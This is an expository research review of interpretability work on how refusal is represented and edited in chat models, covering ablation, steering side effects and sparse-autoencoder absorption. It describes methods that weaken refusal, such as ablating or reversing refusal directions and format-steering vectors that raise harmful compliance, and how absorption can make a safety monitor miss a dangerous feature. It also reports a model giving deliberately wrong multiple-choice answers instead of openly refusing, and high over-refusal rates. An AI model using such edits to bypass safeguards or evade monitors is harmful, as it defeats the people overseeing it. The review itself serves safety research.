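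A linear classifier told the two kinds of refusal apart almost perfectly from the first layer onwards, but Maskey and colleagues discount this result because the two sets of prompts came from different datasets and used different words. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) shows that such accuracy can mean little. In one model, classifiers perfectly separated politically sensitive prompts from neutral ones, but they did equally well at separating prompts about food from prompts about technology. With only 48 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, they could even learn randomly shuffled labels. A useful test has to use categories of prompt that the classifier did not see in training.

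### What the harm component contains

Khindkar and Povarova examined how Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model from Google, refuses harmful requests and questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" (a system prompt is the set of instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation). For each of these two kinds of prompt, they fitted a direction that separated it from neutral questions. The resulting harm and self-reference directions had a cosine of about 0.25. The ordinary difference-of-means refusal direction had a cosine of 0.68 with the harm direction and 0.24 with the self-reference direction.

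To see what the harm component represented, Khindkar and Povarova used a sparse autoencoder and ranked its latents by how much more active they were on harmful prompts than on neutral ones. Automatic labels for the top 15 gave this mixture:

- Three latents were directly about harm: warnings about medication, illegal drug deals and criticism of harmful substances.
- Four concerned subject matter, including biological procedures, programming and security credentials.
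- Four concerned discourse, meaning the way a text is organised or phrased.
- One concerned statements about the model itself, and three fitted none of these groups.

Twelve of the 15 latents that distinguished harmful prompts most strongly were not directly about harm, and some look useful for harmless work in biology and computing. However, the count comes from only ten prompts in each category, and the categories also differed in topic. The harmful prompts included requests for chemical syntheses and ways to break into a computer network, while the neutral ones included questions about the speed of light and the capital of Australia. A programming latent would rank highly in this comparison even if it had nothing to do with refusal. The mixture could therefore reflect an estimate contaminated by topic as easily as a component shared by harmful and benign behaviour. Repeating the ranking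 with harmless prompts about chemistry and computer security would distinguish between these explanations.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained separate classifiers for 55 kinds of harm, including weapons, racial hate and employment scams, and then looked at which words scored highest on each. The top words for employment scams included "website", "chief" and "say", and those for weapons included "the" and "spokesman". Each classifier was trained on only ten harmful prompts and the same ten safe ones, so it could easily have picked up accidental differences between the two sets.

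What the direction carries may also depend on the layer it comes from. Khindkar and Povarova found that in an early layer of Gemma-2-9B-it, the top latents in the harm component mostly concerned procedures, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions. In a late layer, they concerned apologies, safety warnings and calls for help. A direction from an early layer may therefore reflect more of the request's content, and one from a late layer more of the reply's wording.

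The refusal direction in the model's middle layers also carries information about wording. Khindkar and Povarova asked the model questions about itself that it already declined to answer, and added the harmful-versus-neutral difference of means to its activations. The model kept refusing but gave different reasons. In one case, instead of calling its system prompt confidential, it said that revealing the prompt would be irresponsible and harmful. The rate of words and phrases associated with harmful content rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with rates of 1.13 to 2.16 for random vectors of the same size. The word list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects a more formulaic style of refusal.

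The reverse experiment, which added the self-reference direction to harmful requests, affected wording much less. Refusal directions for different subjects are therefore not interchangeable, even when each can influence whether the model refuses.

### Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions

Refusal can interfere with an ability even when nobody edits the model. In preliminary results from Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and the model answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence before each question in which the user announced a plan to do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. The model often chose the wrong option instead of openly refusing.

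The attention modules caused this. Each module contains several *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens. A head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each earlier token. The larger the dot product of the two vectors, the more information the head brings in from that earlier token. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, certain heads combine a query feature for "an answer is needed" with a key feature for "this is the correct answer", and so bring information about the correct option to the current token.

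Goel and colleagues found that the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in 93% of the questions with harmful intent, so the model usually represented which option was right. But a feature they call "refuse and redirect" had become active in the query. This feature is normally active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the answer-selecting heads, it combined with "harm detection" features in the keys to lower the attention scores, often leaving the correct option with a lower score than the wrong one.

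To test this account, the team steered against the "refuse and redirect" feature alone, and accuracy returned to 93%. Steering only the queries in some middle-layer heads had the same result. The role of the harm-detection features is less clear. Weakening the identified feature on the correct option did not consistently restore the right answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%.

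A shared component fits this case best, because answering and withholding an answer depend on the same attention heads. Packing does not fit, since Goel and colleagues found no significant interaction in these heads between the refusal feature and the "correct answer" feature. The other two explanations concern damage from an edit, but accuracy fell here before any edit. Because both features act on the same heads, they would still interfere even if they were perpendicular.

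The base model, which had not yet been trained as a chat assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements. The behaviour therefore appeared in later training, though Goel and colleagues do not know whether that training built a new mechanism or extended an old one. They saw similar interactions when users described medical symptoms and the model sent them to a doctor instead of offering a diagnosis, withholding information that could be useful to a user with no harmful purpose.

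### Reports about internal states

The refusal direction also affects how a model answers questions about itself. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a steering vector for a concept, such as bread, to the activations of Gemma3-27B. They told the model that this might happen and asked whether it detected an injected thought. They judged its success by comparison with trials without an injection, because a model that always said yes would otherwise get a perfect score.

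The unedited model reported 10.8% of the injections and gave no false alarms. After the researchers ablated the refusal direction, it reported 63.8%, with a false-alarm rate of 7.3%. The gap between the reporting and false-alarm rates grew from about 11 to 56 percentage points. The share of injections it both reported and named correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. The researchers saw similar results in four other models.

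Their explanation is that training teaches chat models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial has something in common with refusal. In a separate experiment, they trained models to affirm such states, and detection rates also rose substantially.

The mechanism that detects an injection seems to be largely separate from the refusal direction. In the unedited model, certain features promote the answer "no" by default, and an injected vector activates other features that switch them off. Ablating the refusal direction did not remove this pattern. The main direction that distinguished concepts the model detected from those it missed was also nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine −0.09). Ablation therefore seems to have increased the model's tendency to report injections more than its ability to detect them. However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*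 leaves open the possibility that ablation also gave the model new ways to detect them.

A shared component is again the best fit, here a general tendency to decline or deny. Packing is less likely because accidental overlaps should differ between models, and the effect appeared in five models. Disruption may have contributed, since the ablated model lost coherence when the researchers injected concepts more strongly. But general damage would not explain why true reports increased so much more than false ones.

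### Moral judgement

Reblitz-Richardson found that ablating the refusal direction impaired moral judgement in one model but had little effect on it in another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy of moral judgements fell from 75% to about 60%. Stronger edits to the refusal direction caused larger losses, while ablating random directions left accuracy at about 75%. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, ablating the refusal direction left moral judgement almost unchanged, with scores of 0.73 and 0.75.

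Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests and copied part of the activation for one request into the model while it processed the other. The full copy shifted both refusal and moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson then limited the copy to a small set of directions that represent moral content, computed from moral stories, fables and everyday ethical statements. In OLMo, these directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. In Llama, they reproduced 79% of the effect on judgement and 85% of the effect on refusal. Refusal therefore seems to depend mainly on a narrow sense of harm in OLMo and on a wider range of moral information in Llama.

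The loss in Llama is consistent with a shared component. The results with random directions make disruption an unlikely explanation, and the copying experiment identifies moral content as something that both behaviours use. In OLMo, the ablation had hardly any side effect. This difference between the models is only suggestive, because the OLMo experiment used 42 pairs of requests and a test of a closely related difference was inconclusive. OLMo also refused only 25% of the test requests before the ablation, so it may not be typical of models that refuse more often.

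The cosine between the refusal and moral-judgement directions would not have predicted which model's moral judgement was at risk from ablation. At the token just before the answer, it was 0.10 in OLMo and 0.08 in Llama. By the cosine-squared rule, ablating one direction should remove about 1% or less of the reading along the other in both models, yet Llama's judgement deteriorated. Indirect effects of this kind led Wollschläger and colleagues to look beyond perpendicular directions.

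Many abilities may survive refusal ablation because the model learned them in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, before the refusal direction existed for them to depend on. In OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of only 0.155 between the refusal direction in the chat model and the corresponding direction in the base model. By contrast, the directions for moral content had formed before the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them but did not rebuild them. Later training can still connect abilities learned in pretraining to the refusal direction, as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku's multiple-choice answers.

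Frank's study of political censorship found comparable differences between models. Ablating a direction for politically sensitive content made three of four models answer accurately about subjects they had previously evaded or distorted. The fourth invented historical events in 72% of its answers. Frank concludes that this model's factual knowledge is entangled with the direction, which would make that knowledge another shared component. But some of Frank's edits subtracted several times the activations' projection onto the direction, pushing it well past zero, so disruption could also have contributed to the false answers.

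## What else changes when a model is steered?

Most of the evidence so far comes from removing a direction, whereas steering adds one, usually at every token of every input. Some researchers have steered models towards refusal to make them safer, and measured the effect on their abilities. Others have steered models towards a harmless goal, such as a particular output format, and checked whether they still refused harmful requests. Both groups found large side effects, though probably with different causes.

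### Amplifying refusal

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, refuse more harmful requests. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 latents on the activations after the model's sixth layer, and found 52 latents that were active while the model refused one dangerous request. They clamped each of these to 12 in turn and measured refusal on WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts in which many of the harmful ones are disguised as fiction or research. For their main experiments they used the latent that most increased refusal of harmful prompts.

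| Measure | No steering | Latent clamped to 10 | Latent clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful WildGuard prompts | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Refusal of harmless WildGuard prompts | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Refusal of harmless XSTest prompts | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

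Steering also made the model more resistant in longer conversations where an automated attacker tried to lead it step by step towards harmful content. Clamping the latent to 12 lowered the attacker's success rate from 55.9% to 32.6%.

Steering that increases refusal can be expected to increase over-refusal too. The lower MMLU and GSM8K scores are harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the steered model refused a benchmark question. It gave wrong answers instead. Its MMLU score fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose option C far more often than any other. Accuracy fell in every MMLU category, even those that seem unlikely to be sensitive, such as mathematics.

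In one control experiment, O'Brien and colleagues steered the model with a latent that makes it bring up Western philosophy, whatever the question. Amplifying this latent could lower benchmark scores even more than amplifying the refusal latent did. The model also invented facts, such as that the computer scientist Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the damage probably reflects a general limitation of steering with latents, not a trade-off between safety and ability, although their abstract suggests that refusal may be more entangled with general abilities than researchers had thought.

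Clamping the philosophy latent also made the model refuse more harmless prompts and fewer harmful ones. In a sample of 250 WildGuard prompts, the refusal rate rose from about 6% to 30% for harmless prompts and fell from about 58% to 34% for harmful ones, so the steered model refused both at nearly the same rate. However, the classifier that counted refusals may have misclassified replies that turned to philosophy.

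The way the damage grew with steering strength also suggests disruption. In Llama-3.1-8B, O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal latent to a series of values:

| Clamp value | Refusal of harmful prompts | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1 | 67.5% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| 3 | 82.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 84.5% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

Between 2 and 3, refusal rose by less than six points while GSM8K accuracy fell sharply. MMLU accuracy fell more gradually. The steeper drop on GSM8K may partly come from the test's format, since a GSM8K answer takes many tokens of working and one error can make it wrong, whereas an MMLU answer is a single letter.

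The damage from steering depends on more than how far the activations move. Clamping a different refusal latent in Phi-3 Mini to 12 left GSM8K accuracy at 76.9%, compared with 35.6% for the main latent. Both latents have directions of length one, so the two edits moved the activations by similar distances. The second latent also had a weaker effect on refusal, so the later layers may respond less to its direction. The philosophy latent is an imperfect control too, because O'Brien and colleagues found it among the latents that were active during a refusal. Their experiments show that amplifying a latent can damage abilities that have no special connection with refusal, but they do not rule out some sharing between refusal and those abilities.

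The trade-off was much better at lower strengths. Clamping both refusal latents in Phi-3 Mini to 4 cut the success rate of one type of automated attack from 53.8% to 13.0%. MMLU accuracy fell by three points and GSM8K accuracy rose by two.

Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic had tried to reduce social bias by steering with latents in *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024). As O'Brien and colleagues recount, the Anthropic team also found that steering could produce the intended behaviour while reducing general performance. They also found that the texts on which a latent is active do not reliably predict what steering with it will do. Researchers usually label latents by looking at such texts, so steering with a latent that has a harmless label may still have harmful effects.

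### Harmless goals and weaker refusal

Steering for a purpose unrelated to safety can make a model refuse less. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, found that even random directions can do this. They added random vectors to the activations of several open chat models and tested them on 100 harmful requests, all of which the unedited models had refused. Harmful compliance rose to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. They counted a reply only if it was both harmful and coherent.

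Averaged over 1,000 random steering directions per model, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 4.6% of harmful requests and Qwen2.5-7B with 3.8%. Steering at the same strength lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy by less than 1%. General damage to the model therefore doesn't fully explain why it failed to refuse, since Llama could still answer exam questions at that strength.

Korznikov and colleagues then tested 1,000 latents from a sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B, which also gave an average compliance rate of 4.6%. In a separate test on one request, with the same layer and steering strength, the latents produced compliance rates 1 to 4 percentage points higher than random directions did. In the main test, 817 latents led the model to comply with at least one of the 100 harmful requests, but none did so for more than 35. Many of the most effective latents had labels that sounded harmless, such as one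 for verbs that express possibility. A latent that weakened refusal for one category of harm was seldom much more likely than average to weaken it for another, so a developer could not establish that a latent was safe by testing it on a few harmful prompts.

Korznikov and colleagues compared the refusal direction with the 30 latents that had weakened refusal on the most requests. The mean cosine was only 0.027, close to the typical size for random directions, so there was almost no direct overlap to explain the effect. A latent could still affect refusal indirectly, by changing what later layers compute, as Wollschläger and colleagues found for perpendicular refusal directions.

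Disruption fits the scattered pattern and the success of random directions better than a shared component does. The vectors in these experiments were about as long as the activations, and adding a vector that long can shrink every other reading by about 29%, as in the earlier example of rescaling. The model might then answer a request that it would otherwise narrowly refuse, even if most of its other behaviour stays intact. This would also explain why different vectors affected different requests.

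In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied steering that a developer might use to improve a product. They computed their first vector, meant to reduce over-refusal, from harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful reply. On harmless prompts, it reduced Gemma-7B's refusals from 18% to 1%. But the same method raised Llama-3-8B's compliance with 400 harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. This is weak evidence of a hidden connection between helpfulness and harm, because the vector is a refusal direction with its sign reversed. The result confirms Maskey and colleagues' finding from ablation that an edit applied to every input can hardly reduce mistaken refusals without also reducing correct ones.

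The second vector is a better test because its purpose was unrelated to refusal. It was the average difference between activations on prompts with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format. In Llama-2-7B, steering with it raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% on prompts that called for the format. It also raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%.

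To find out why, Xiong and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models' probabilities for each next token. The difference was largest over the first few tokens of the reply and then quickly levelled off. Earlier research had suggested that safety training mainly affects these opening tokens. A model that begins with "I can't" usually continues to refuse, while one that begins in some other way, such as with a curly bracket, tends to go on to answer.

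On this account, JSON formatting and refusal compete for the start of the reply, and would do so even if their directions were perpendicular. Refusal and answer selection compete similarly for the same attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The account may also help explain why random steering disrupts refusal much more easily than it lowers MMLU accuracy, since a small change in the first few words can decide the whole reply.

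Xiong and colleagues also argue that steering makes the model represent harmful requests as harmless. They plotted activations from a late layer on a two-dimensional map and drew a boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. Steering with the JSON vector moved 58.2% of the harmful prompts across it. However, they made the map with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances, so the boundary may not correspond to anything in the full activation space. The dot product between the JSON vector and a harmfulness direction would be a more direct measure.

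### Which behaviours change together

These experiments each followed a few side effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, cast a wider net, with five steering methods, three models and 17 datasets. They changed one kind of behaviour at a time (compliance with harmful requests, hallucination or bias) and measured how much everything else moved:

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before steering)²)

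The average covers all the datasets outside the target. Because the formula squares each change, improvements count as much as losses.

Social behaviours and normative judgement changed the most, whichever behaviour Siu and colleagues were steering. The social behaviours were sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user), favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and trying to prolong the conversation. Normative judgement covered moral dilemmas and political opinions. The largest drop in a social behaviour score was 76%. The entanglement score for reasoning stayed below 2%.

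This looks like the opposite of O'Brien and colleagues' result, in which reasoning collapsed. One likely reason is that Siu and colleagues discarded edits that greatly changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement rose sharply in most cases and often more than doubled. The filter probably removed the edits that caused the most general disruption, leaving side effects on behaviours closer to the target. The tests also differ. Siu and colleagues used another language model to judge the social behaviours from free text, and its scores may reflect a slight change of tone, whereas a multiple-choice reasoning score changes only if the model picks a different option.

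The side effects differed between models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. If hallucination and politics shared a component that all language models learn, the political answers should have shifted the same way in both models. The difference suggests a more accidental cause, such as packing or a contaminated estimate. In one experiment, Siu and colleagues steered Llama to stop contradicting the text it was given, and it became more biased, did worse on moral questions and complied with some harmful requests.

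In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested whether the angle between two directions predicts such effects. Raj steered four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters along difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. Steering along each vector at several depths and measuring the other six behaviours gave 1,176 measurements. The cosine between two vectors had a correlation of 0.29 with the change that steering along one caused in the other behaviour, so it weakly predicted which way that behaviour would move. It barely predicted the size of the change, as the correlation was only 0.04 when signs were ignored.

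### How much steering a model tolerates

Raj also asked how strongly one can steer a model without losing more than a fixed amount of ability. For each model and behaviour, and separately for increasing and decreasing the behaviour, Raj chose the strength that had the greatest effect while keeping the estimated loss on three multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, within the limit. Raj then tried the same strength on new questions. To pass, the steering had to keep its intended effect and stay within the limit on all three tests.

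| Permitted loss | Cases where some steering fitted the budget | Cases that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

Under the strictest budget, the intended effect persisted in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from the ability tests. Some of those failures may be statistical, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the budget, which is hard to achieve for a one-point loss with about 1,500 questions per test.

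Steering that stayed within the three-point budget on the chosen tests still harmed other abilities, with GSM8K accuracy falling by an average of 10.2 points. This estimate is rough because Raj used only 64 GSM8K questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

Raj's controls help separate the intended effect from the damage. The steering vectors changed the target behaviour by an average of 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random vectors of the same length changed it by about 0.001. Vectors computed from the same examples with shuffled labels also had almost no effect, as did random vectors that disturbed unrelated text to the same degree. The intended effect therefore depends on the particular direction. Damage to general language ability, measured as the rise in prediction error on Wikipedia text, had a correlation of 0.82 with the length of the added vector relative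 to the activations. Both disruption and interference would grow with steering strength, so the correlation alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Reversing the sign of the vector can help distinguish overlapping directions from general disruption. If two directions overlap, adding v raises the reading of the other feature and subtracting v lowers it by the same amount, whereas disruption should do damage either way. In Raj's tests with free-form replies, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both increased hallucination, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. This looks like disruption, although the test used only 24 prompts per model. In the same tests, steering against refusal lowered the refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards it also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51, even though the vectors had been chosen for their effects on multiple-choice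 questions. Sycophancy moved in the intended direction both ways.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that some weak steering vectors slightly improved Gemma-2-2B's MMLU accuracy, and that reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This suggests that weak steering can produce side effects through interference between overlapping features, even where strong steering mostly causes disruption.

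Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods of changing a model's behaviour, including ordinary prompts and further training, on two Gemma 2 models. The goal was to make replies express a given concept, chosen from a list of 500. The prompting method used another language model to write a short instruction for each concept. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, with every quantity measured on a scale from 0 to 2:

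| Method | Gain in the target concept | Loss of relevance to the question | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

A-PSR learns a vector for every layer and varies its strength from token to token. Its replies expressed the concept more strongly than those produced with the written instruction, but they strayed further from the question. The difference-of-means vector did worse than the instruction on all three measures.

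The full comparison covered eleven side effects, including losses in knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness, changes in social bias, harmful compliance and over-refusal. In both models, no method that edits activations had a stronger intended effect than the written instruction without also having larger side effects on average. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings of the eleven measures, and the result held in more than 99.8% of them. It held in about 90% when the weightings concentrated on a few measures.

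Their targets were general concepts rather than safety behaviours. Prompting also has side effects when the target is refusal. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a system prompt that told Phi-3 Mini to behave responsibly. It changed MMLU and GSM8K accuracy by no more than one point, but raised refusal of harmful WildGuard prompts only to 69.5%. It also raised refusal of harmless XSTest prompts from 21.6% to 55.2%, a larger increase than clamping the refusal latent caused.

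Prompting also helps identify what causes the side effects of steering, because a written instruction changes the same behaviour through the model's ordinary computation. If expressing a concept inevitably interfered with arithmetic or fluency, prompting for that concept should do similar damage. Prompting did much less, so most of the damage from steering probably comes from the way the edit changes the activations. Over-refusal, however, rose both with prompting and with steering the latent, which suggests that refusing harmful requests and refusing similar-looking harmless ones share a component.

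### Why removing refusal costs less than amplifying it

Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction with almost no effect on MMLU or GSM8K scores in most models, whereas O'Brien and colleagues roughly halved both scores by amplifying a refusal latent. These results are compatible because a strong signal along the refusal direction can disturb abilities that don't depend on that direction.

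An example with invented numbers shows how much larger the second edit is. Suppose a maths question produces an activation of length 10, with a reading of 0.5 along the refusal direction, and harmful requests usually produce a reading of 6.

- Ablation removes the 0.5 and so moves the activation by 5% of its length. A feature whose direction overlaps with refusal by 0.1 changes by 0.05.
- Raising the reading to 8 moves the activation by 7.5. The same overlapping feature changes by 0.75, which is 15 times as much.
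- The amplified activation has a length of about 12.8. After rescaling, everything perpendicular to the refusal direction is 22% smaller than it would have been without the edit. Ablation leaves the length almost unchanged.

Ablation removes only the activation's existing component along the refusal direction, which is usually small on a harmless question. Amplification adds a large vector even when the input has nothing to do with refusal.

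The later layers may also respond to the added signal as they would to a harmful request. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an active refusal feature lowered multiple-choice accuracy to about chance, often without the model openly refusing. Something similar may have happened in Phi-3 Mini, which gave wrong answers and favoured option C. This cannot fully explain the errors, because amplifying the philosophy latent harmed performance just as much.

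This explanation relies on comparing experiments that differed in several other ways. O'Brien and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder latent, while Arditi and colleagues used a difference of means. More importantly, Arditi and colleagues selected a direction partly because ablating it had few side effects, while O'Brien and colleagues selected the latent that increased refusal the most. A fair test would ablate and amplify the same direction in the same model and compare the damage for equal changes in refusal.

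Siu and colleagues offer some indirect support. When they reduced refusal, the two methods that use ablation produced between 4.5 and 9.4 units of intended change for each unit of entanglement, while the three methods that add a vector stayed below 1. But in several cases the additive methods hardly changed refusal, which partly explains their low ratios.

The advantage of ablation also applies mainly to general abilities. When Siu and colleagues reduced refusal, nearly everything else they measured changed, especially sycophancy and attempts to prolong the conversation. Only the hardest reasoning test was largely unaffected. Ablating the refusal direction also lowered TruthfulQA scores in Arditi and colleagues' experiments and impaired moral judgement in Llama-3.1-8B.

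The same arithmetic applies to directions for harmful behaviour. Removing one should have few side effects if the projection of activations onto it is close to zero on ordinary inputs, which researchers can check before they edit anything. If the projection is large on ordinary inputs, ablation will change those activations a lot and lose some of its advantage over amplification.

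## Do sparse autoencoders separate harmful features from benign ones?

A large enough sparse autoencoder (SAE) might give a harmful and a benign feature separate latents, even if superposition gives the two features similar directions. A researcher could then edit the harmful latent without changing the benign one. SAEs look well suited to this because they typically have 16 to 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions.

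In the earlier worked example, ablating the harmful direction lowered the benign reading of a harmless activation, (3, 4), by 36%. An ideal SAE would represent (3, 4) as five times the benign direction, with the harmful latent at zero. Setting that latent to zero would leave this activation unchanged but completely remove the harmful feature from inputs that contain it, even though the two directions still overlap.

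Even an ideal SAE could not separate a component that harmful and benign behaviour share. If harmful and harmless requests both activate the same chemistry feature, an ideal SAE would have one latent for that feature, and it would be active on both. Real SAEs also fall short of this ideal in ways that affect editing and monitoring.

### Splitting and absorption

A broad latent in a small SAE often becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which is called *feature splitting*. For example, a "mathematics" latent might become separate latents for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with separate latents for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". They regard this kind of splitting as fairly harmless, since a researcher can easily find the separate latents and edit them all at once.

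*Absorption* is harder to notice. A general latent is inactive on some of the inputs it seems to cover because a more specific latent has taken over its role there. In the open model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that was active on most tokens beginning with S, but not on "short". Instead, a latent for the word "short" was active, and its direction included a small "begins with S" component. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter, but it had no significant effect if they removed the "begins with S" component from the latent's direction beforehand.

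The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that two features have perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂, that each has the value 1 when active, and that the second is active only when the first is. "Begins with S" and "short" are related in this way. When both features are active, the activation is w₁ + w₂, and an SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

| Solution | General latent | Specific latent | Sum of latent values |
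|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | Active, writes w₁ | Active, writes w₂ | 2 |
| Absorption | Silent | Active, writes w₁ + w₂ | 1 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but absorption gives a lower penalty when the penalty grows with the sum of the latent values, as it commonly does. If the SAE requires directions of length one, the specific latent needs the value √2, or about 1.41, which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption. Limiting the number of active latents also favours absorption, because it uses one latent instead of two.

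Training can also move from the first solution to the second gradually. Shi and colleagues write the steps in between with a number δ that goes from 0 to 1:

general latent = ReLU(h·(w₁ − δw₂)), which writes w₁

specific latent = ReLU(h·w₂), which writes w₂ + δw₁

When both features are active, the latent values are 1 − δ and 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁, which equals w₁ + w₂ for every δ. It stays perfect as δ rises from 0 to 1, while the sum of the latent values falls from 2 to 1. This is one idealised path, so it shows what the penalty favours but does not prove that every trained SAE ends there.

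Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a small experiment. They built artificial activations from four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, and trained an SAE with four latents on them. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent, but still recovered the two unrelated features. The experiment had no superposition, so an SAE can mix features even when their directions are perpendicular.

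They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 35%, with more absorption in larger and sparser dictionaries. These figures come from a single task, naming the first letter of a word, and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

### A dangerous chemical that goes unnoticed

Absorption could affect safety work, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model represents "dangerous chemical" along (1, 0) and "chlorine" along (0, 1), and every mention of chlorine activates both directions. A question about chlorine then produces the activation (1, 1). The SAE has a general "dangerous chemical" latent, but its "chlorine" latent has absorbed the danger component and outputs (1, 1) by itself.

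- A monitor that watches the general latent sees zero and raises no alarm, although the dot product of the activation with the danger direction is 1.
- Setting the general latent to zero has no effect on this question, so the danger feature remains.
- Setting the chlorine latent to zero leaves (0, 0). This removes the danger feature, but also what the model needs to answer a question about swimming pools.
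- Ablating the danger direction itself leaves (0, 1), which removes the danger feature and keeps chlorine.

The ordinary direction is more precise here than either latent. Tests on other chemicals would not reveal the gap, because the general latent works correctly for them. The gap could also undermine attempts to make a model unlearn a subject by suppressing the latents for that subject. In the first-letter experiments, linear probes were also more accurate than any SAE's best latents.

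Latents can also be inactive for a reason unrelated to absorption. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, report that other active latents can keep safety-related ones below their threshold, so a monitor that checks only active latents would miss them.

### Changing the size or the training of the dictionary

An SAE with fewer latents than there are features can reduce its reconstruction error by merging features that often occur together, which is known as *hedging*. For example, a small SAE might have a single latent for chemistry and poisoning because the two subjects often appear in the same texts. Editing that latent would affect both. Unlike absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity, hedging comes from the reconstruction error, so weakening the sparsity penalty does not solve both problems.

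In SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs that Shi and colleagues review, increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and made latents easier to describe in all seven designs tested. But it also made absorption worse in every design except the Matryoshka SAE. This design trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, so the smallest part has to rely on general latents.

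*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to try to reduce splitting and absorption. Ordinary sparsity penalties treat each activation separately, but this one compares how latents behave across a whole batch, using the square root of the sum of each latent's squared values.

To see why this helps, take a batch in which 20 inputs contain only the general feature and 5 contain both features, with all directions of length one:

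| Penalty | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all latent values | 20 + 10 = 30 | 20 + 5√2 ≈ 27.1 |
| Sum of the two batch-wide values | √25 + √5 ≈ 7.2 | √20 + √10 ≈ 7.6 |

The ordinary penalty is lower with absorption, while the batch-wide penalty is lower with separate features. Jin and colleagues compare each latent only with the latent most similar to it in direction. They multiply the penalty by the squared cosine between the two directions, so the penalty is zero when the directions are perpendicular.

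On Gemma-2-2B, the new penalty reduced both feature splitting and absorption without making the reconstruction worse. Matryoshka SAEs had less splitting and absorption still, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Jin and colleagues prove that their penalty discourages absorption when the general feature is sufficiently common and strong compared with the specific one. This condition held for 88.1% of the absorbed pairs they checked.

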